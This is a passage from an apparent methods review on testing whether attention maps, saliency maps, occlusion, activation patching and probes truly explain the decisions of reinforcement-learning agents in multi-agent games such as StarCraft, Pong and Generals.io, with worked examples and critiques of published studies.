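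However, the choice of score may weaken the conclusion. The baseline of 0.704 is also the score Kendiukhov reports for predictions made directly from layer 13's attention weights. If the scores after each change also came from those weights, they don't measure the model's own output. That would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 after removing every head in layer 14, or the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, since none of these can affect attention in layer 13. A test on an agent should measure changes in its action probabilities.

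Kendiukhov attributes the null result to redundancy, meaning that many parts of the network carry the same information. Suppose a policy gives retreating a score of 1 and attacking opponent 1 a score of 4, with two heads each contributing 2 of the 4. The softmax then gives attacking a probability of 0.95. Removing one head lowers this to 0.73, so the agent still usually attacks, while removing both lowers it to 0.27. Someone who removed one head at a time and recorded only the most likely action would conclude that neither head mattered.

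Compensation by later heads can hide an effect more completely. Suppose an early head normally copies opponent 1's health into the agent's own token, and a later head copies it only if the early head hasn't. Removing the early head then doesn't change the action, because the later head copies the health instead. To detect this, a researcher can remove the early head while holding the later heads' outputs at their values from the original run. If the action now changes, the later heads were compensating.

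Kadem and Zheng's review suggests that attention heads in language models are often redundant. They report that when Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019, most removals made little difference. So if changing one head doesn't change the agent's decision, that is weak evidence that the agent ignores an opponent. The evidence is stronger if the decision stays the same after blocking attention to the opponent in every head and layer that can affect the action.

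### A test for an agent that attends to opponents

A paper might report that its new agent gives most of its attention to one opponent and conclude that this attention guides the agent's choice of target. The following protocol tests that conclusion on saved states where at least two living opponents are within shooting range.

1. **Choose the head and the row in advance.** The row must be able to affect the action. The researcher should also write down a prediction, such as "moving weight from opponent 1 to opponent 2 will make the agent less likely to attack opponent 1".
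2. **Check the code.** Replacing the weights with identical copies should leave the action probabilities unchanged. The real changes should alter the head's output.
3. **Change only the weights on opponents.** Keeping their total fixed prevents the test from also changing how much the head takes from allies or history tokens. In this example, opponent 3 has the least health:

| Pattern | Opponent 1 | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | All other tokens |
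|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Equal | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Equally sharp random | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Weakest opponent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

4. **Block connections.** Use knockout on the most-attended opponent, first in one head and then in all heads and layers. As a control, do the same to another opponent or an ally.
5. **Remove heads in groups.** Replace their outputs with averages, and compare the result with removing equally large random groups of heads.
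6. **Measure the probabilities.** Report the total variation distance, the change in the probability of attacking each opponent, and how often the most likely action changes. For an agent that picks the action with the highest value, report the change in the gap between the top two values.
7. **Repeat on the old agent and on other seeds.** Use the same states and the same rule for choosing heads.

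The equally sharp random pattern matters most when the paper's argument is that the new agent's attention is more focused. Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Neither equal nor random weights change the action probabilities | The choice doesn't depend on this head's pattern, or other parts of the network make up for the change. |
| Equal weights change them, but random sharp weights don't | Concentration matters, but not which opponent receives it. |
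| Random sharp weights make the agent attack the newly favoured opponent | The choice of target depends on where this head attends. |
| Random sharp weights change the actions in no consistent direction | The change may simply have disrupted the network. |

The third result would be good evidence for the paper's conclusion, especially if the old agent's choice of target responded less to the same change.

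A researcher could also give the old agent the new agent's attention weights on the opponents. If the old agent's choices improved, that would suggest that its even attention had been making them worse. If they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the old agent's later layers never learned to work with sharp attention.

These tests only affect information that passes through attention, and in some designs information can also take other routes. In UPDeT, residual connections carry what the agent observed about enemy 2 directly to the output token that sets the value of attacking it. Blocking all attention to enemy 2 would still leave the agent with plenty of information about it. If the decision stayed the same, that would show that the agent can choose its target without that attention, but not that it ignores the enemy.

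## Change the ally or opponent and see whether the decision changes

Changing an opponent, either in the agent's input or in the game, tests all the routes by which information about it can reach the policy at once, while blocking attention to it leaves other routes open. This test measures reliance, which is how much the policy's actions change when an input or internal component changes. The simplest version is occlusion, which removes or blanks one entity token and compares the action probabilities before and after.

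### A bright opponent and a dark ally

Suppose an agent can retreat, advance or hold its position. In the row that feeds these actions, an opponent has an attention weight of 0.60 and an ally has 0.05. A researcher removes each in turn:

| Input | Retreat | Advance | Hold | KL divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Without the opponent | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
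| Without the ally | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities $q$ are from the original ones $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

Removing the ally changes the agent's action probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.70 ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.60) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the agent would now usually advance. Removing the opponent hardly changes those probabilities, although the opponent's cell in the heatmap is twelve times as bright as the ally's.

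The KL divergence is about 370 times as large for the ally as for the opponent, while the total variation distance is only 20 times as large. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so it exaggerates ratios like this one. Reporting the probabilities themselves avoids the problem.

The comparison also needs a correction for some networks, such as UPDeT, where deleting an enemy's token removes the option of attacking that enemy. Suppose the agent attacks enemy 1 with probability 0.50, attacks enemy 2 with 0.25 and retreats with 0.25. Deleting enemy 2 changes these probabilities to 0.67, 0 and 0.33 even if nothing else in the network changes, which makes the KL divergence infinite. A fair comparison leaves out the deleted action and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1 in both cases, which in this example shows no change.

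### Five ways to change an entity

| Change | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the token with zeros or averages | Does the decision depend on anything in this token? | The agent may react to the filler. |
| Mask the token so that the network skips it | Would the agent act differently if the input didn't include this unit? | Attention shifts to the other tokens, and the agent may never have met this combination of units. |
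| Swap in another plausible entity | Does the decision depend on a particular property, such as health? | The new entity may contradict the rest of the observation. |
| Move the entity in the simulator | Would the agent respond to a real change in the game? | The move may change other things, such as which units are in range. |
| Patch its activations from a matched state | Does the decision depend on what the network carries at this point? | The patched activations may not fit the rest, or the information may already have moved to another token. |

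Swapping in a value from another saved state is usually the most specific test. If the agent attacks a wounded opponent, one can swap the opponent's health and leave its position unchanged. If the agent then switches targets, it was relying on health. A null result applies only to health, since the agent may still rely on the opponent's position.

Clues can also remain elsewhere in the observation. A StarCraft agent sees each visible ally's last action, so if an ally has just attacked opponent 2, the agent still has some information about opponent 2 after that opponent's token is removed. Agents with memory may have stored the information earlier, in which case the change has to start several steps before the decision.

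### When the agent has never met the altered input

A policy may respond to a strange input in a way that has nothing to do with the missing ally. Hong provides a useful measurement from the plain network in SMACv2, which reads a fixed number of ally slots and so receives some empty ones in small battles. Hong filled the empty slots in different ways and compared the results with the usual zeros:

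| Filler in the empty slots | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 46.0% |
| Weak noise | 0.007 | 50.0% |
| Stronger noise | 0.136 | 56.7% |
| Average of the real allies | 0.096 | 40.7% |
| Copy of a real ally | 0.101 | 45.3% |

The win rates vary too much between seeds to rank the fillers, but the KL divergences are informative. Noise produced a divergence of 0.136 even though these slots contained no ally, so a similar divergence in an occlusion test of this network could come entirely from the filler. The attention network masks empty slots, and its divergence never exceeded 0.021.

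Setting a unit's token to zero can be a poor way to occlude it, even when the network has a mask. Hong zeroed an ally's token but left the mask marking the unit as present. In StarCraft, zeros normally stand for a dead or unseen unit, so the network received contradictory information. This is another reason to be cautious about the close match between occlusion and attention in that experiment.

*CausalAgents* (2022) removed road users more carefully when testing models that predict where vehicles will go. It marked a road user as invalid at every time step, then checked that each model ignored all of that road user's data.

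Even correct masking can bias a comparison between two agents. STAIRS-Former randomly dropped ally and opponent tokens during training, so its agent was trained to act with units missing. An agent trained without this practice may change its actions more when a unit is masked, but that doesn't mean it relies on the unit more. Swapping one real unit for another is fairer here, because both agents were trained with units like the replacement. Repeating the test with several fillers also helps, because it shows whether the ranking of the entities stays the same.

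### When two entities carry the same information

If we remove only one entity at a time, we can miss that an agent relies on a group. Suppose an agent retreats with probability 0.7 if it sees at least one of two allies behind it, and 0.3 if it sees neither. Removing either ally alone leaves the probability at 0.7, but removing both lowers it to 0.3.

Shapley values split the credit between allies whose effects overlap by adding the entities in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. If whichever of two allies comes first adds 0.4 and the other adds nothing, each gets 0.2. With $n$ entities there are $2^n$ possible groups, so researchers usually sample some of the orders.

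Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used a variant of this method on models that predict the paths of pedestrians and vehicles. On standard benchmarks, the models relied only on the past path of the person or vehicle being predicted, although the models' designers had partly credited their accuracy to reasoning about interactions. But the models picked up some interactions in a task with richer social behaviour.

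Newer driving models do respond to other road users, but not always usefully. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, found that a few road users made predictions more accurate and many made them less accurate, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Which ones helped also varied considerably between training runs of the same model. Their Shapley values measure each road user's effect on the prediction error, so a positive value means that the model relies on a road user it would do better to ignore. A policy could likewise rely heavily on information about an opponent and play worse because of it.

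### Atrey, Clary and Jensen's test of saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, the researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had additional evidence. Nine of the 46 used attention maps, and none of these nine had been tested.

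Some of the claims were hard to test. Atrey and colleagues could not see what observation would refute one paper's claim that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. They recommended stating which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims in a simulator that let them edit the game and redraw the screen. Blurring pixels changes the picture but not the game, and can produce an image that no game would generate. Editing the game avoids this but may change more than intended. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy. The researchers called this a "fat-hand" intervention and preferred changes that kept the relevant relationships intact, such as mirroring the whole board.

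The agents were convolutional networks without attention. Atrey and colleagues made saliency maps for each agent from gradients, from blurring small regions, and from masking whole objects, which is a form of occlusion.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Heatmaps often light up around a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, which people took as evidence that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, expecting the bright area to move with the tunnel. Instead, the bright area got weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

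In Amidar, a maze game in which the player avoids enemies, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, so the agent might have been using it to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in every case, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency on the score stayed much the same. With the object-masking maps, the change in saliency correlated only weakly with the change in reward (0.04 to 0.27). Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant, although their table gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

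In Amidar, nearby enemies looked brighter on the blur maps, as one would expect if the agent had learned to watch for them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The link in ordinary play probably came mostly from something else that varied with distance.

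The agent did rely on the score, as the maps suggested, and few people would have guessed this without a map. But the assumption that a brighter score meant greater reliance was wrong. The results for tunnels and enemies are less conclusive than they may seem, because these tests measured how the maps changed, not where the agent hit the ball or whether it dodged. The agent may still aim at some tunnels. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't explain its behaviour by themselves.

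### What later Atari tests found

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that a map still can't be checked against a trained network's true mechanism, because nobody knows that mechanism. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can be calculated. Researchers can use it to test explanation methods on a complicated system whose mechanism is known, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism of an agent that plays on the console.

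Maps can still correctly predict which agents a change will harm. Beylier and colleagues added up saliency by object in Breakout and found that about 60% of it fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN agents, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO agents. Changing the bricks' colour made DQN and QR-DQN fail almost completely, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score and wall harmed none of the four, which makes it much more likely that the failures came from reliance on how the bricks looked rather than from the unfamiliar colour alone.

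The clearest case involving an opponent is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the built-in opponent follows the ball with its paddle. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used blurring to study an agent that beat this opponent more than 95% of the time. The agent seemed to attend to little except its own paddle. Maps from later agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

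Simulator tests showed that these agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) credits the finding to Delfosse and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that agents played worse when the opponent was hidden or moved differently. In one variation, the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the ball harder to return only if the agent is relying on the opponent's paddle.

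*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents might use this shortcut, because they learned better policies against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only part of the time. That evidence was weaker, since the first opponent may have been easier to beat.

The Pong agents do rely on their opponent, so a heatmap that highlights the opponent would be correct about that. It would still be wrong to conclude that the agents had learned how the opponent plays. Distinguishing reliance on the opponent from knowledge of how it plays requires breaking the usual link between the opponent and the ball, and removing the opponent alone doesn't do that. *JAXtari* (2026), a newer simulator, includes ready-made versions of Pong in which the opponent moves randomly, stays still after each shot or stands in a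 different place.

### An attention map that partly passed

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, designed an Atari agent to make its attention maps more informative. All of the agent's visual input must pass through four attention heads, with no residual connection to bypass them. Each head spreads its weights over a grid of 540 screen locations.

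Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with a blur test. After running the agent for more than 200 frames, they blurred one spot of the last frame at a time and measured how much the action probabilities changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the spots that affected the action matched the map of one head. Another head, which attended to spots further along possible paths, mainly affected the agent's estimate of its future reward, so its map would be a poor explanation of the next action. They judged the match by eye and didn't report a correlation.

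In Seaquest, they also pasted an extra fish into the picture at a time and place where fish never appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish wasn't part of the game and couldn't die, so the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent reacts to enemies it sees and hasn't just memorised when they arrive, although the paper shows only one such sequence.

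In a third test, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the head's largest to zero and let the agent keep playing. Its scores in four games stayed broadly the same. The agent therefore didn't need the dim regions of the map, but the test can't show that it needed all the bright ones.

### Patching an entity's activations

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Suppose a policy's score for attacking minus its score for retreating is −2 when opponent 1 is healthy and 3 when opponent 1 is nearly dead. The two states are otherwise identical. A researcher runs the healthy state, but overwrites the vector for opponent 1 after the first layer with the one from the other run. If the difference becomes 2, the patch has closed most of the gap:

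$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{original}}{\text{donor}-\text{original}}=\frac{2-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=0.8$$

The decision then depends heavily on the information in that vector about the opponent's health. Both vectors come from real states, so patching avoids artificial fillers, but their combination may still be new to the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* discusses this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists it as a weakness of patching, along with backup routes and information spread over many activations. It recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

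*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) used such a control on language models trained to play a board game. Activations from a random, unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases, so the paper's main effect was not just disruption. Policies that sample random noise can also act differently by chance, so *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used the same noise with and without the patch in its tests of robot policies.

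Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, compared patching with attention weights in a two-layer transformer for number theory. The network receives 128 numbers that describe an elliptic curve, a type of equation, and predicts whether the curve has rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). It is right about 99% of the time. Konda patched one position at a time between curves of different rank and averaged the effects over 200 pairs. These are some of the results:

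| Position | Rank by patching | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 5 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | outside the top ten | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Patching position 31 had the largest effect, although that position received almost no attention. Position 11 had the highest attention weight in the table but was not in the top ten by patching effect. The attention map was right at a coarser level, since the network attended more to prime-numbered positions and seven of the top ten were prime, although only 31 of the 128 positions are.

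The mismatch needs careful interpretation, partly because the weights come from one head in one model, which Konda chose to represent 50 training runs. The patching effects are also small, with even position 31 closing only 3.4% of the gap between the two curves. A patch can have little effect even at a position the network uses, if the two curves have similar values there. The same applies to a patch between two states in which the opponent has nearly the same health.

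The result also depends on which layer is patched. In the second layer, the effect was concentrated in the summary token from which the network makes its prediction, presumably because the information from the other positions had already moved there. A researcher who patched an opponent's token only in a policy's last layer could wrongly conclude that the opponent didn't matter, so it is safer to patch every layer in turn.

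### Why one decision is not enough in a game

Occlusion, swaps and patching usually compare single decisions, and the size of a change in a decision can be a poor guide to its effect on the game. In the first example, the agent switched from retreating to advancing when the ally disappeared. If either choice would have won the battle, that large change made no difference to the result.

Small changes can also add up. Removing the opponent gave a total variation distance of 0.02, so with the random draws matched as closely as possible, the agent would take a different action 2% of the time. If the distance were the same at every step of a 50-step battle, the chance of at least one different action would be $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64%.

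After that first difference, the other players respond. If the agent advances, an opponent may turn to face it, which gives an ally time to escape, and every later observation is different. A test that stops after one decision doesn't measure these later effects. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) shows how to divide an action's total effect on the outcome into the part that passes through agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in the environment.

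A closed-loop test keeps the intervention in place as the game continues and measures its effect on return or win rate. To test whether the agent relies on seeing opponent 2, one would hide that opponent from the agent at every step but let it keep moving and shooting. Suppose the agent normally wins 78% of its battles, but wins 60% with opponent 2 hidden and 76% with opponent 3 hidden. That would suggest that seeing opponent 2 helps the agent win. Hiding opponent 3 is a necessary control because it shows how much the win rate falls just from hiding a unit.

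Closed-loop tests need many games, because even with 500 battles in each condition and win rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points. Starting both conditions from the same positions and random seeds can reduce the noise. The result can also depend on whether the opponent is hidden from one agent or from the whole team, since teammates who can still see it may compensate.

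The results can also exaggerate reliance. One bad action can lead the agent into situations it never met in training, where it makes more bad decisions for unrelated reasons. Reporting the change in action probabilities over time alongside the win rate helps show whether the agent went wrong immediately or only after it reached unfamiliar states.

### Important to the result, or important to see?

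Another closed-loop test changes what an agent does instead of what another agent sees. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, which scores each member of a team by replacing its actions with random ones and measuring the change in the team's return.

Trying every combination of agents and time steps would take too long, so EMAI trains a second set of networks to choose whose actions to randomise. It rewards them for randomising as many actions as possible while keeping the team's return close to normal. EMAI treats an agent as important at a given point in the game if these networks rarely randomise its actions then.

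To check these scores, Chen and colleagues randomised the actions of the agent that EMAI ranked highest at each step, and compared the loss with that from choosing an agent at random:

$$\text{RRD}=\frac{|R_e-R_o|}{|R_r-R_o|}$$

Here $R_o$ is the normal return, $R_e$ is the return when EMAI chooses the agent, and $R_r$ is the return when the agent is chosen at random. If $R_o = 20$, $R_e = 12$ and $R_r = 16$, the score is 8/4 = 2. A score of 1 means EMAI does no better than random choice.

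The experiments covered three StarCraft battles, two football tasks and two navigation tasks, with 500 episodes per experiment. EMAI scored highest on all seven, by 11% to 118% over the three other methods. This check favours EMAI somewhat, because the score measures the effects of random actions and EMAI trains on those effects. In a second, more independent check, adding noise to the observations of the agents that EMAI chose also did the most damage. In a battle with eight Marines on each side, it lowered the team's reward by 1.43, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the other methods.

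EMAI measures an agent's importance to the outcome, which is different from another policy's reliance on seeing it. Consider how a Marine might treat its allies:

| Ally | Randomise the ally's actions | Hide the ally from the Marine |
|---|---|---|
| A healer that follows the Marine and heals it without any help | The team loses more often. | The Marine acts the same way. |
| A weak unit that does little damage but shows the Marine where to stand | The Marine may follow it to the wrong place. | The Marine no longer knows where to stand. |
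| A weak unit at the edge of the battle | Little changes. | Little changes. |

The healer is the case most likely to confuse a reader of heatmaps. It might be essential to winning and still have a dark cell in the Marine's map, without any fault in the map or the Marine. Conversely, EMAI could rank the second ally highly because the Marine reacts to where that ally goes, even though its fighting adds little.

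*SMACv2* (2022) trained StarCraft policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, with no information about allies or enemies. They did as well as ordinary policies on the easy maps of the original test bed and won a fair share of battles on some harder maps. The enemies were important to the result, since the agents had to kill them to win, but the policies couldn't have relied on seeing them. A high win rate therefore doesn't show whether an ordinary policy trained on the same maps uses its view of the enemies or has learned a similar fixed routine. Hiding the enemies from that policy during play would help to distinguish the two.

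## Test what the agent represents about others and whether it uses it

An agent can rely on seeing an opponent without representing much about it, as the Pong agents did when they used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. To find out what an agent represents, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact about another player from the agent's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is decodable, but the agent uses it only if changing it inside the network changes what the agent does.

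### Choose a fact the agent has to infer

An opponent's hidden goal, its next action or the location of a unit the agent has never seen is a much stronger target for a probe than the current position of a visible ally. A probe could read that position from almost any network, even an untrained one.

*SkyNet* (2026) tested both kinds of target in a card game. It scored its probes, which predicted quantities, by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the total value of the opponent's hidden cards, R² was 0.168 in a network with extra training outputs that encouraged it to track hidden information. No probe on the ordinary network scored above zero for hidden cards. The paper also counts a rise from −1.062 to −0.334 on the true score difference as an improvement, but both probes did worse than guessing the average, so neither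 score shows that the information was present.

Some facts about the future are also easy to guess, such as the next position of a car that usually drives straight ahead, which mostly follows from its current position and speed. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained probes to predict where nearby vehicles would be one to four seconds later. In a policy that imitated recorded driving, more training data increased the probes' advantage over the raw input mainly for vehicles that drove straight or fitted no category. The advantage stayed much smaller for vehicles that turned or reversed, which a driver most needs to anticipate. Reporting results for these vehicles separately shows this difference, which an average over all vehicles can hide.

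### Train the probe and compare it with simpler ones

Suppose the question is which of three bases an opponent will attack.

1. **Choose the activations.** The vector for the agent's own token after each layer is a good start if the action depends on that token. Probing every layer shows where the information appears.
2. **Collect examples.** Run the trained policy for a few thousand episodes without changing it. Save the activations at each step, and add the correct answer once the opponent has attacked. It helps to include games that other policies played. As *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) points out, a probe can score well on an agent's own games partly because the agent keeps the game in a small set of states.
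3. **Split by episode.** Use some episodes to train the probe and others to test it. Neighbouring time steps are nearly identical and share the same answer, so a probe that trains on step 20 of a battle could get step 21 right by recognising the battle.
4. **Train a linear probe.** For each base $k$, it learns a vector $w_k$ and a number $b_k$, computes the score $w_k^\top g+b_k$ from the activations $g$, and predicts the base with the highest score. A linear probe can do little of the inference itself, so a good score suggests that the network has done it.
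5. **Train the same probe on other inputs.** Use the raw observation and the activations of an untrained network with the same design.

The last step often changes the conclusion. Here are some invented results:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always guesses the most common base) | 50% | 0 |
| Raw observation | 60% | 0.20 |
| Untrained network | 64% | 0.28 |
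| Trained network | 75% | 0.50 |

Recovery, the measure in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, is the share of the possible improvement over the most common answer that the probe achieves:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}}$$

The opponent attacks one base half the time, so always guessing that base would be right 50% of the time. The probe's 75% accuracy should be compared with that figure, not with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three bases. A probe on an untrained network reaches 64%, because even random layers combine the inputs in ways that can help a linear probe. Only the remaining 11 points are evidence of something the agent learned.

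If the agent has no memory, its activations can't contain any information that isn't in the current observation, so training can only make that information easier for a probe to read. If the agent has memory, the probe on raw observations should also receive the earlier ones. Otherwise it will do worse because it has less information, regardless of how well the agent represents its opponent.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the information may be present in a form a linear probe can't detect, or the probe may have too few examples to find it.

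### Check whether the probe is memorising

A more flexible probe may find information that a linear one misses, but it may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

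$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could memorise random labels almost as well as it could predict real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about the language model.

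Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two sets of activations. The linear probe scored 97.2% on the model's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify from the first layer. The same reversal could happen with two agents if the map or the opponent's unit type is easier to identify from one agent's activations.

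In a game, a probe can also rely on the time step. If opponents usually retreat late in a battle, a probe could predict retreats from the time step alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models, where a probe could rely on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls gave all states at the same position the same random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. In all 50 probes at the main layers, the real labels gave better results than the shuffled ones, so position alone did not explain the scores. A similar control for a game would shuffle the opponents' goal labels among episodes at the same time step on the same map.

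*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because their random labels create an unnatural task whose best solution is pure memorisation. For example, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes a measure based on description length and reports that it needs less tuning of the probe.

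*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the target. For an agent, this is weak evidence, because a probe for a visible ally's position could be highly selective even if the network had only copied the position from its input. The control task therefore can't substitute for a comparison with the raw observation.

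### Reading other agents' goals

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on agents in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. Each agent saw its own position and velocity and the positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but had no memory. Matiisen and colleagues trained linear probes on each agent's activations to predict which landmark each of the others would end up covering. They used 4,000 episodes, held out a quarter for testing, and trained a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps.

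Probes on the first hidden layer were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They did better than probes on the raw observation or the second hidden layer. Probes on the agent's chosen actions did no better than chance.

The evidence supports a more modest conclusion than Matiisen and colleagues' claim that the agents learned to model each other's intentions. The probes beat chance at the very first time step, before the agents had seen any of the others' behaviour, so some of the accuracy must come from the starting layout. An agent often ends up at a landmark near where it starts. A linear probe can't calculate distances from raw coordinates, but the nonlinear features in a hidden layer give it some help. Two further comparisons would show how much the agents had learned about each other: a probe on an untrained network, and a simple rule that predicts each agent will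 go to its nearest landmark.

The study also found that agents trained with the original method developed fixed preferences for particular landmarks, a problem that applies to most games. In one run, agent 3 covered landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes where the team covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict its goal almost perfectly by giving the same answer every time. Matiisen and colleagues therefore took their main results from agents trained with their order shuffled in each episode, which removed these preferences.

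Those preferences also made the original agents poor partners, so a probe would have scored highest on the agents that adapted least well to others. Matiisen and colleagues paired agent 3 with two scripted agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was left free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was.

### An attention head that locates an unseen general

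A heatmap can itself provide evidence about a hidden fact if researchers compare it with the truth over many games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* with an agent for Generals.io, a strategy game in which each player tries to capture the other's general. Players see only the cells they own and the cells next to them, so the enemy general usually stays hidden for much of the game. The agent ranked first on the public one-on-one ladder for ten weeks in a row and beat the player the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67.

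The agent's transformer divides the board into 64 patches and has seven layers of eight heads. In one head, attention seemed to settle on the place where the enemy general was hiding. Straka and colleagues checked this over 2,048 games, or 1.5 million turns, by comparing the patch with the most attention with the general's true location:

| Phase of the game | Peak on the right patch | Peak within one patch |
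|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, general still unseen | 32% | 79% |
| After seeing the general | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle phase matters most because the general is hidden and the agent has to infer where it is. Once the agent has seen the general, the general's location is part of the input, so the 94% is only evidence that the head can find something visible. No probe is involved, so the result also can't come from a probe learning the answer by itself.

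Straka and colleagues report that this head ranked first of 56 in attention to the general's patch. Some head will always rank first, and a ranking doesn't show how far ahead it was. Still, a result of 32% over so many turns is unlikely to be luck. It would take more seeds to find out whether the same training would produce such a head again.

Chance is also too easy a baseline. Before the agent had met the enemy, the peak was within one patch on 23% of turns, about twice the rate for random guesses, probably because the rules place the two generals at least 17 steps apart. Exploration rules out more patches, and the place where enemy units first appear suggests a direction. If these clues left 16 equally likely patches, a random guess among them would be right 6% of the time. A better baseline would combine the map rules, the explored cells and the distance an army could have travelled.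 Human.exe, an older rule-based program, already infers the general's location from changes in the scoreboard and from where armies reappear, so its guesses would be a demanding comparison.

Straka and colleagues write that their results support the view that the head represents plausible locations but "do not establish its causal role in the policy". The attention comes from the network's value token, which presumably feeds the estimate of who will win, so it may have little effect on the agent's moves. One could test this by moving the head's attention to another plausible patch and checking whether the agent sends its army there.

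Straka and colleagues found that most heads had no clear meaning and that information was largely spread across the network, so an uninformative map doesn't show that the agent lacks the information. A paper that showed only one of the other 55 heads might have given the impression that this agent didn't represent its opponent's position.

### Edit the information and predict what the agent will do

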